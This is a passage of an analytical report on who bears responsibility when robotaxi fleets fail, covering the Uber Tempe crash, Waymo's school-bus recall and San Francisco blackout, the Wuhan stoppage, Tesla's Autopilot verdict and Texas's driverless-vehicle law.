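The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this tendency in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude,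 stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes rather than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

The best-known example in self-driving cars is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the crash probably happened because Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and rarely checked whether they were paying attention, although it had recordings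 that would have shown this.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez, who had been in the car, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She is the only person with a criminal conviction over the crash.

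Vasquez bore some responsibility, since her job was to watch the road and she had a brake pedal. But the case still fits Elish's description, because the company faced no criminal consequences for decisions that made a distracted driver more likely and more dangerous. The Novi agent had less control than Vasquez. The agent could answer a question but couldn't choose its wording or the camera view, and didn't decide whether the car should act on the answer.

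In Austin the formal consequences went to Waymo, which received the police citations and had to file the recall. One reason is that the driver's seat was empty, so there was nobody at the scene to charge. The outcome might change if a child died, because prosecutors would have a log showing that one agent gave a wrong answer seconds before the impact. That would be far easier to explain to a jury than a flaw in how Waymo's software weighs such answers.

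### What a recall can repair

Federal law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles or equipment with a safety defect, notify the owners and repair the defect free of charge. These rules suit a carmaker that has sold defective cars to the public, but Waymo owned all 3,067 of the cars it recalled and had finished updating them 23 days before it filed its report. It entered "No Dealers" and "No Owners" in the form's fields for dealer and owner notification dates.

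The recall still had some use because it put Waymo's explanation of the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy, which the November 2026 query is meant to test. But the recall form describes a product, with a component, a part number and production dates. Waymo identified the defect as software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was running later software, and Waymo's report doesn't mention remote assistance.

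NHTSA could try to broaden what counts as the product. Its information request defined the driving system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which could cover the wording of the question put to a remote assistant and the rule for accepting the answer. Both are software that Waymo could change across its fleet at once. The assistant's training, workload or supervision is harder to treat as defective equipment. NHTSA regulates vehicles and their parts, and the states license drivers, but a remote assistant is neither vehicle equipment nor a driver.

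Two later Waymo recalls show that a recall can affect operations to some extent. In one, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on software to keep its cars out of floodwater, and NHTSA recorded these steps as an interim remedy. In the other, NHTSA recorded a restriction on freeway driving as the interim measure for cars that might enter closed construction zones. A similar restriction around school buses would have given Austin much of what it wanted. But in both recalls the operating limit was meant to last only until Waymo repaired defective software, and a software repair can't fix a staffing problem.

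This could complicate the recall query, in which NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. If the software still makes cars drive off too soon, the agency can press for another recall. But the update may have worked as Waymo described if some cars later passed buses because human agents gave wrong answers.

Aviation regulates the aircraft and the airline separately. The Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs to a type of aircraft, and it also certifies each airline, including its training and crew hours. American robotaxi companies have no federal equivalent of the airline certificate. California's permits, which cover remote assistance as well as the cars, come closest.

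The NTSB plans to issue safety recommendations, which it can address to a fleet operator as well as to a manufacturer or regulator. It could recommend that Waymo reword its question or require a second answer before a car passes a school bus. But its recommendations are not binding, and Koopman points to six recommendations on automated driving, going back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated federal regulators' responses unacceptable.

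## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: a whole fleet stops at once

Hundreds of Waymo cars were driving in San Francisco during a blackout, and remote assistants could not answer their requests fast enough. This happened three weeks before a remote assistant gave one car in Austin a wrong answer.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the CPUC, some signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back to the depot, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for remote assistance rose far above normal, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.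 and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two stops per vehicle, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported the figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Some of the stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two.

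A judge at the CPUC had also asked how long the stoppages lasted and whether anyone was in the cars. Waymo explained how passengers can get out of a stopped car. It didn't say how many passengers there were or how long any car was stopped, so a two-minute lane blockage counts the same as a two-hour one.

At least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the PG&E fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times, the city's emergency director testified, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, a city spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Futurism. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually personally contacted Waymo's chief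 executive to demand that the company clear its cars off the streets, according to the California State Assembly.

### Why the cars requested confirmation

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it crosses, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo had not yet adapted them to the current size of its fleet.

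For one car at one broken signal, the check is sensible, because a mistake could send the car into cross traffic and a few seconds' wait does little harm. But the wait gets longer when many other cars are also waiting. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning such requests are often inadequate, and that this can cause worse delays than a shortage of staff alone. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In a jam like that, an answer only helps if it goes to the car at the front, and a system that treats each car as independent can't identify that car.

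Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation at dark signals. It also gets an internal alert when confirmation requests suddenly increase. In March 2026 it told the city's supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added.

### When every car needs help at once

Some invented numbers show how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose 800 cars are on the road in San Francisco, 70 agents serve only those cars, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The agents can clear 140 requests a minute. (This is generous, because Waymo's real 70 agents serve its fleet in every city.)

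On an ordinary evening, each car might send one request an hour, for example about a double-parked van, which makes about 13 requests a minute across the fleet. Because the causes are unrelated, the requests are spread out, and the total rarely goes above 25 a minute, which 13 agents could handle.

In a blackout, the requests have a common cause. Say each car now sends one every two minutes:

- Requests arriving: 800 ÷ 2 = 400 a minute
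- Requests cleared: 70 × 2 = 140 a minute
- Growth of the backlog: 400 − 140 = 260 a minute

The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. It levels off once 520 cars are waiting and the other 280 are sending 140 requests a minute, the most the agents can clear. Each car then drives for two minutes and waits for nearly four.

A company that staffed for average demand, even with a fivefold margin, would have had far too few agents on the evening when the city most needed clear streets. A six-hour blackout once a year would raise the year's average only from 13.3 requests a minute to 13.6.

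### Ways to shorten the queue

The load on the agents is the number of cars, times the requests each car sends per minute, times the minutes each request takes, divided by the number of agents. In the example it is 800 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 70, or about 2.9. Anything above 1 means the agents fall behind. Each remedy changes one part of this sum:

| Remedy | What brings the load down to 1 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
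| More staff | 200 agents instead of 70 | Nearly all are idle on ordinary days |
| Fewer requests | One per car every 5.7 minutes instead of every 2 | Less human checking of doubtful crossings |
| Smaller fleet | 280 cars instead of 800 | Fewer rides every day |
| Earlier withdrawal | 520 cars off the road before the surge | Passengers lose their rides during an emergency |

In practice the load needs to be well below 1, because requests arrive unevenly.

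Waymo has relied mostly on reducing requests, which costs little and takes effect across the fleet, but a car could misjudge an intersection with nobody checking. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo hasn't said how many of them a human confirmed first. Extra staff would help with emergencies that no programmer foresaw, if they could start quickly. Waymo told the supervisors that it can add assistants as demand rises, but it evidently couldn't add them fast enough on 20 December.

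Withdrawing cars earlier would probably have helped most that day. Signals had been failing since noon, and Waymo was already bringing some cars in by 3 p.m. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the cars were still coping at that point. For the same reason, the new alert may come too late. In the example, if the blackout reaches all 800 cars at once, more than 450 stop within five minutes. An alert based on the power failure itself would give more warning than one based on requests. Withdrawal also needs care, because cars driving home have to cross the same dark signals. Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back in waves.

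Waymo now seems readier to take its cars off the road early. During heavy rain on 18 November 2026, it reduced its Bay Area fleet and then paused service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Even so, one car stopped in front of floodwater that morning and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Five days later, Waymo paused service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

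After the blackout, a critic quoted in Carrier Management (2025) called on regulators to demand proof that fleets could handle an earthquake, which comes without warning. Smith points out that if wireless networks had failed along with the power, the cars could not have received any remote assistance. They would then need to be able to clear the road by themselves, however many remote agents were available.

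### Duties towards emergency crews

California's newest rules address several of the failures of 20 December. Since July 2026, companies have had to staff an emergency telephone line whenever their cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter beside it can reach remote staff within 30 seconds.

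These rules would have spared a dispatcher most of those 53 minutes. But San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters get through to them. Waymo blamed the slow answers on its emergency line on a surge in requests from its cars. A company can therefore meet the 30-second limit in a crisis only if those requests can't tie up the people who answer the phone.

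Local emergency officials can now send an *emergency geofencing message*, which marks an area that robotaxis must avoid. Covington says operators must direct their fleets to leave and stay out within two minutes. In March, Waymo would not commit to connecting its software to the city's own "avoid the area" notices, but the rule now requires it to act on the emergency messages. This is a rare power for San Francisco, which cannot regulate robotaxi companies, as Supervisor Bilal Mahmood complained in The Voice of San Francisco.

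Geofencing works better for a burning building than for a blackout. A company can send the instruction in two minutes, but a boxed-in car can't follow it. If officials had ordered the cars out of a third of the city at 5:30 p.m., hundreds would have driven through dark intersections at once. The same order at 2 p.m. might have worked well.

The new immobilization reports must note when several cars are stuck together, but they seem to leave out cars that eventually drive on by themselves. If so, the DMV would have received reports on about 60 of the stops on 20 December and none on the other 1,500. The CPUC does count stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo claims confidentiality for these counts in its quarterly reports. It made the same claim about the blackout figures at a hearing on 9 January, then released them voluntarily three weeks later.

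There appears to be no public report of officials using a geofencing message since July, and no blackout of similar size has tested the 30-second line. The November floods came closest, but Waymo suspended service on its own initiative.

### What the state concluded

Neither the CPUC nor the DMV appears to have published a finding on the blackout. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address. In May 2026, the commission's staff asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and messages to passengers.

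By then Waymo had applied to carry passengers in more of California. San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the blackout and the danger of stalled cars blocking its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review. Staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. Safety on the road was the DMV's responsibility, and wider policy belonged in the rulemaking. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August.

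The DMV has since restricted Waymo, but its freeway ban concerned cars entering construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Almost a year after the blackout, no state agency seems to have said publicly whether Waymo had enough staff for its fleet.

### The Wuhan stoppage

A similar stoppage in China brought a much faster response. Gioino (2026) reported that more than 100 robotaxis froze in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026), though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit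 from behind. An Apollo Go representative claimed to know of no widespread malfunction and offered to look into it only if given a vehicle number (City News Service, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

Police blamed the Wuhan stoppage on a "system failure", but the cause was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) reported on it the next day. If the police were right, the cause was different from San Francisco's, where the cars and the remote agents were all working but there were too many requests. A fault in a system that all the cars share can stop them no matter how many agents are on duty, and the remedy is to repair the fault.

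Within weeks, China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, including those of Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension was hard on companies whose cars had not stalled, but any large fleet could stop all at once, so there was a case for reviewing their fleets too before they grew.

### A failure without a defective car

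Even if every Waymo car in San Francisco worked as designed on 20 December, the fleet would still have blocked the streets. Testing one car at a dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because a single car gets a response to its request in seconds. Product liability and recalls both depend on finding a defect, so they are poorly suited to the blackout.

Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, hasn't reached a minimal risk condition, and that its system arguably belongs at Level 3. One could therefore call the design defective, which is a fair criticism of any car that waited in an intersection. But even if all 520 waiting cars in the example had pulled over to the kerb, their passengers would still have been stranded, and the agents would still have been answering barely a third of the requests the cars would otherwise have sent.

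The fleet operator decides how many cars to send out, how many agents to employ and when to recall the cars. PG&E caused the blackout but could not recall any robotaxis. If a separate developer had written the software, that developer would have controlled how often the cars requested help, and the operator would have needed to know how often they would do so in a blackout before deciding how many agents to employ. Waymo had both the operator's and the developer's information, so it could have calculated before the blackout how many agents it would need.

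It is much less clear that Waymo will pay for the disruption. Thousands of people may have lost a few minutes each, which is rarely worth a lawsuit, and Smith describes first responders as effectively subsidising the companies whose cars they deal with. California's new penalty for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes might have applied to the delayed ambulance, but it is capped at $10,000. A charge for each minute a car blocks a lane would give operators a stronger reason to hire more agents or withdraw their cars sooner. To set such a charge, the city or the state would need to know how long the cars were stopped, and Waymo has not released those times.

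## Tesla in Texas: one company as maker, owner and operator

Unlike Waymo, which keeps the cars it puts on the road, Tesla sells most of the cars it builds. Private owners can use Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but must watch the road while the car steers. Since June 2025 Tesla has also run robotaxis in Austin, whose passengers don't have to watch the road. When a car using Tesla's technology hits someone, there may therefore be a driver to blame, or only the company.

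### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver. Angulo and Benavides's family nevertheless brought a product liability case against Tesla, and in August 2025 a Miami jury found the company 33% responsible. The jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million in total, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla's part of the bill, as broken down in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), was:

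- $19.5 million to Benavides's estate
- $23.1 million to Angulo
- $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, appears to be pending.

Even if Tesla loses, it may not owe the full $243 million. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they now disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own $43 million share, which would cap the punitive award at $129 million and the total at $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would raise the cap to $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

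Several outside groups support Tesla's appeal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant itself behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still bear only a third of the blame for a crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues more persuasively that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. A maker can't easily predict which features a jury will later demand. Still, courts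 have long compared a product's design with feasible alternatives, so the verdict is less novel than the Chamber suggests.

Tesla owed only $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages because the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee, the driver. If a Tesla robotaxi with an empty driver's seat had caused the same crash, and a jury had valued the harm the same way, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million unless the jury found somebody else at fault. The claimants would still have had to prove a defect or carelessness.

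### Who the operator is in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* rewrote the state's rules for driverless vehicles in 2025. Under the 2017 law, the owner of a self-driving vehicle counted as its operator, but only for judging whether it had obeyed traffic law. Now the driving system is the operator whenever it is engaged, but police must issue any ticket to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorization, to the company that holds the authorization.

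These definitions leave two gaps. The software is also the operator at Level 3, but the ticket rule covers only Levels 4 and 5, so the Act names nobody to receive a Level 3 car's ticket. A "human driver" has to be in the vehicle, which excludes the Tesla staff who sometimes drive a stuck car remotely. If the driving system is disengaged while they drive, the Act doesn't identify any operator.

The Act also doesn't specify who pays for a crash. A company might argue that the software, not the company, was the operator. This shouldn't protect it from a claim that the software was defective or that its staff ran the fleet carelessly, because neither claim requires the company to be the operator. But the Act doesn't help the owner of a scraped car either, since it doesn't give the company a human driver's duty of care.

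A company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. It must provide a written statement that each vehicle:

- can obey traffic law
- has a recording device
- has a driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails
- is registered and titled
- is insured

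It must also give the state police a plan that explains to emergency crews how to contact its staff and move its vehicles. The department must approve the application if it is complete. Authorization is free and never expires, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Running a commercial service without it is a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

| | California | Texas |
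|---|---|---|
| Evidence before driverless service | 100,000 test miles for an ordinary car, and a safety case | The company's written statement |
| Permission to carry paying passengers | Separate CPUC permit | Separate ride-hailing permit |
| Insurance | Means to pay $5 million in judgments | Whatever Texas requires for that use of the vehicle |
| Traffic offences | Notice to the manufacturer, with no set penalty | Ordinary ticket to the authorization holder |
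| Regular reports to the state | Mileage, crashes, malfunctions and immobilizations | None in the Act |
| Immediate restriction of a dangerous fleet | Yes | No |

Texas is stricter than California about tickets, because a robotaxi company gets the same citation as a human driver. Its light application process is also easier to defend than it looks, since requiring 100,000 test miles would provide only weak evidence of safety. But Texas doesn't require a safety case like California's, so TxDMV can authorize a company without learning how many remote staff it employs or how it investigates crashes.

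### How Texas can stop a fleet

TxDMV can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public, meaning that its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The department must first send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. Suppose it allows 14 days and the company does nothing:

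- Day 0: the department sends notice
- Day 14: the department issues its decision
- Day 24: the company requests a review, on the last day it can
- Day 34: the department upholds the decision, and the restriction takes effect

The cars can keep driving for those 34 days. The company can then demand a hearing before the state's administrative judges, and if the judges don't hold it within 60 days of the final decision, the restriction lapses. California's DMV, by contrast, could ban Waymo from freeways at once. TxDMV can, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

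The slow procedure protects companies if the regulator misreads the evidence, and a company that corrects the fault in time avoids any restriction. The injury threshold is harder to justify. TxDMV says it is unlikely to act in cases below that threshold, yet a traffic jam like the one during the San Francisco blackout could block ambulances even if no car were in unsafe condition. Austin couldn't step in, because the Act bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles.

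Texas residents can submit safety complaints to the state through a process that TxDMV (2026) launched in June. They have less say before a service expands. In California, anybody could protest Waymo's request to the CPUC to carry passengers in more of the state, as San Diego's transit agency did.

### Who has authorization

The authorization requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026. According to Parameter, state records that week showed 577 Waymo vehicles authorized for ride-hailing, along with 317 from Avride, 47 from Nuro, 42 from Tesla and 35 from Zoox. Trucking companies also need authorization. The state police list several of them, including Aurora and Kodiak, among the companies with emergency plans (Texas DPS, *Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

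By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the register and Waymo had 1,321, according to *單日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seat cars built without a steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla added another 285 Cybercabs on 26 November, for a total of 1,107, but that riders had logged only 518 of them on the road. Riders probably miss some cars, so 518 is a minimum. But registration is free, so the total of 1,107 doesn't show how many carry passengers.

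A business that fills every role can still divide liability between two companies. Tesla's authorization is in the name of Tesla Robotaxi, LLC, according to EVMagz. The owners of a limited liability company are not normally responsible for its debts, so if this one had few assets, a person suing over a badly run fleet might have trouble collecting from it. A claim over defective software could still be brought against Tesla, Inc., which built the cars.

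### From a dozen Model Ys to the Cybercab

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). Electrek reported that NHTSA had sent Tesla questions before the launch and that Tesla asked the agency to keep all the answers confidential.

Tesla has since removed the observers, whom it calls safety monitors, from many of its cars. According to the company's first robotaxi safety report, cited by IT之家, its cars drove 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October 2026, and more than that in Austin. Since 11 November, the Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat.

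The Cybercab joined the Austin service on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency checks afterwards. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard, and NHTSA wants to know how far that certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car without manual controls.

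Zoox, whose vehicles also lack a steering wheel, obtained federal approval in July before charging for rides. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's decision to ignore that process "gobsmacking", as quoted in Bode's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026). Tesla's position has some logic, since a rule about where a driver's mirrors go serves little purpose without a driver. NHTSA's current administrator has said that driverless cars don't really need mirrors or steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). But the agency has proposed a rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals, which suggests that it thinks the existing rules require them.

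The result could affect Tesla's standing in Texas, where companies must declare compliance with federal standards. But the Act refers to the driving system rather than the whole car, so Tesla could argue that a missing brake pedal doesn't make its declaration false.

NHTSA is also considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The evidence so far is thin, as the petitioner supplied links to three videos. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

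The Cybercab was involved in eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver on board (Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Eight crashes are too few for a reliable crash rate, particularly without the number of miles the Cybercabs drove.

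### What the redactions hid

For most of its first year in Austin, Tesla marked the narrative in every robotaxi crash report as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that it was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so. Outsiders could see the month, the city, the speed, the type of object and the severity of any injury, but not who had hit whom. Torque News observed that without the narratives, nobody could assess the crashes involving a cyclist and a bus.

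Fortune (2026) estimated in February that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash about four times as often.

In May 2026 Tesla made the narratives of all 17 crashes to date public. They fall into four groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
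|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| Tesla's driving system hit an object or a parked vehicle | 6 |
| A remote driver hit a fence or a barricade | 2 |
| A dog or a reversing car hit a moving Tesla | 2 |

The cyclist, on a pedicab, and the bus had each hit a Tesla waiting at a red light. Tesla's secrecy had therefore made its software look worse than it was, but had also concealed the two crashes in which the company's own staff were driving remotely. Electrek (2026) has since reported a third such crash, in Houston.

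The narratives are not enough to validate the fourfold comparison or to reverse it. Federal reports include contacts that few human drivers would report, such as a tyre touching a curb at 2 mph, which makes the robotaxis look worse. But all 17 cars had a safety monitor on board, and the monitors may have prevented other crashes. Outsiders can tell from these reports that Tesla's system had trouble with small obstacles such as chains, hitches and poles, but not how often it would crash without a monitor.

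*The Washington Post* sued to obtain federal data on crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software works, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. It also claimed that disclosure would cause it "financial and economic harm", Electrek reported. The risk of helping competitors is a fair reason to withhold the software version, but a poor reason to withhold what happened in a crash, such as a pedicab clipping a mirror.

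One of Waymo's public narratives, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, describes a car in Austin reversing out of a driveway in April 2026 into the path of a Waymo travelling at 21 mph. But Waymo also withholds some information. It sued California's DMV and won the right to keep its technical analyses of collisions secret, according to The Next Web (2022). Its narratives therefore describe what happened on the street, but often not why the software acted as it did.

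Tesla and Waymo also each favour the disclosure rules that suit them. In California, Tesla's ride-hailing cars had a driver using Level 2 assistance. Waymo wanted such services to file the same quarterly reports as robotaxis, and Tesla called the proposed requirement burdensome (Electrek, 2025).

Tesla has continued to publish at least some robotaxi crash narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Records of crashes in privately owned Teslas were still redacted in November, including those of three more fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson identified. The public therefore learns less about crashes in privately owned Teslas, where the driver is the first to be blamed, than about robotaxi crashes.

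### When owners lend their cars to the fleet

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised since 2016 that owners will be able to add their cars to a shared Tesla fleet and earn money from them. They may soon be able to do so. DoNews' *特斯拉在得州注册Cybercab超1100辆* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun limited sales of the Cybercab, with the first deliveries due in December 2026, and plans to let buyers connect their cars to its robotaxi network. This news brief is machine-written and is weak evidence for the details.

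A Model Y owner might drive to work at 8 a.m. with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on. If the car hits a cyclist, the owner is the driver and the first to answer for the crash, as McGee was. At noon, the same car might be carrying a paying passenger on a trip Tesla assigned, with nobody at the wheel. If it hits a cyclist then, the owner is at work and may not know where the car is.

Texas law treats the software as the operator at noon, so responsibility depends on who holds the authorization. Tesla could list the car under its own authorization, and would then receive the tickets and any order to correct a fault. The Act's ride-hailing provisions seem to provide for this arrangement, since they let a company use driverless vehicles that it owns or that run "under a contract with the company". But the Act doesn't clearly require it. The owner could apply instead, and either the applicant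 or the manufacturer may sign the statement about what the vehicle can do. Tesla could therefore sign that statement, assign the trips and take a share of the fares, while the owner held the authorization and got the tickets.

Tesla could argue that this is fair because it would only be running a marketplace, and the owner chose to put the car to work. The owner does control some things that matter, such as keeping the tyres in good condition and the cameras clean. But Tesla would be the fleet operator in practice, whoever owned the car, because it would choose the trips, employ the remote staff, hold the logs and write the software. It could explain a crash, stop every car and fix the fault, while the owner could do little more than take one car out of service.

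If a Cybercab's owner never rents it out, TxDMV would have no authorization to suspend, because cars for personal use don't need one. Any ticket would go to the owner. McGee could have looked up and braked, but the owner of a Cybercab has no brake pedal and may not even be in the car when it runs a red light.

Texas could settle who is accountable in a shared fleet by requiring whoever assigns a driverless car to paying passengers to hold the car's authorization. Tesla would then be responsible for the driving, and owners for the tyres and camera lenses.

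## Ride-hailing companies that run other firms' driving systems

If Texas required the company that assigns a robotaxi's trips to hold the car's authorization, the rule would suit Tesla, which both assigns the trips and writes the software. It would suit Waymo's cars in Austin less well, because riders there book them through Uber. Uber would get the ticket when a car driven by Waymo's software illegally passed a school bus.

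Uber sold its own self-driving unit in 2020 and now offers other firms' self-driving vehicles on its app. These vehicles were running in seven cities by August 2026, and Uber expected to commit more than $10 billion to bringing them to market, according to Yildirim's *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (2026).

### Three partnerships

Uber's share of the work depends on the partner. In this table, "Not stated" means that neither the companies' announcements nor the official records settle the point.

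| Job | Waymo (Austin and Atlanta) | Avride (Dallas) | Nuro and Lucid (San Francisco Bay Area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the cars | Waymo | Avride | Uber or fleet companies it picks |
| Holds the state permit | Waymo in Texas; not stated for Georgia | Avride | Nuro, for testing |
| Takes bookings | Uber | Uber, for some of the cars | Uber, once service starts |
| Monitors or assists the car | Waymo | Avride's operator in the driver's seat; remote staff not stated | Nuro in testing; later perhaps Uber or a contractor |
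| Cleans, charges and maintains | Avomo, a contractor | Not stated | Perhaps Uber or a contractor, with warranty repairs from Lucid |
| Insures | Not stated | Not stated | Nuro in testing; not stated for paid rides |
| Reports crashes | Waymo | Avride | Nuro, as the test permit holder |

Uber and Waymo's announced plans for Austin and Atlanta had Uber managing and dispatching the fleet, including cleaning and repairs (Fortune, 2024). Uber then passed the depot work to Avomo, which cleans, inspects, charges and maintains the cars. Waymo kept the driving system, real-time monitoring and roadside help, according to Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city*. An injured rider can contact human support through Uber's app or inside Waymo's car (Fox Business' *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*), so the first call could go to either company.

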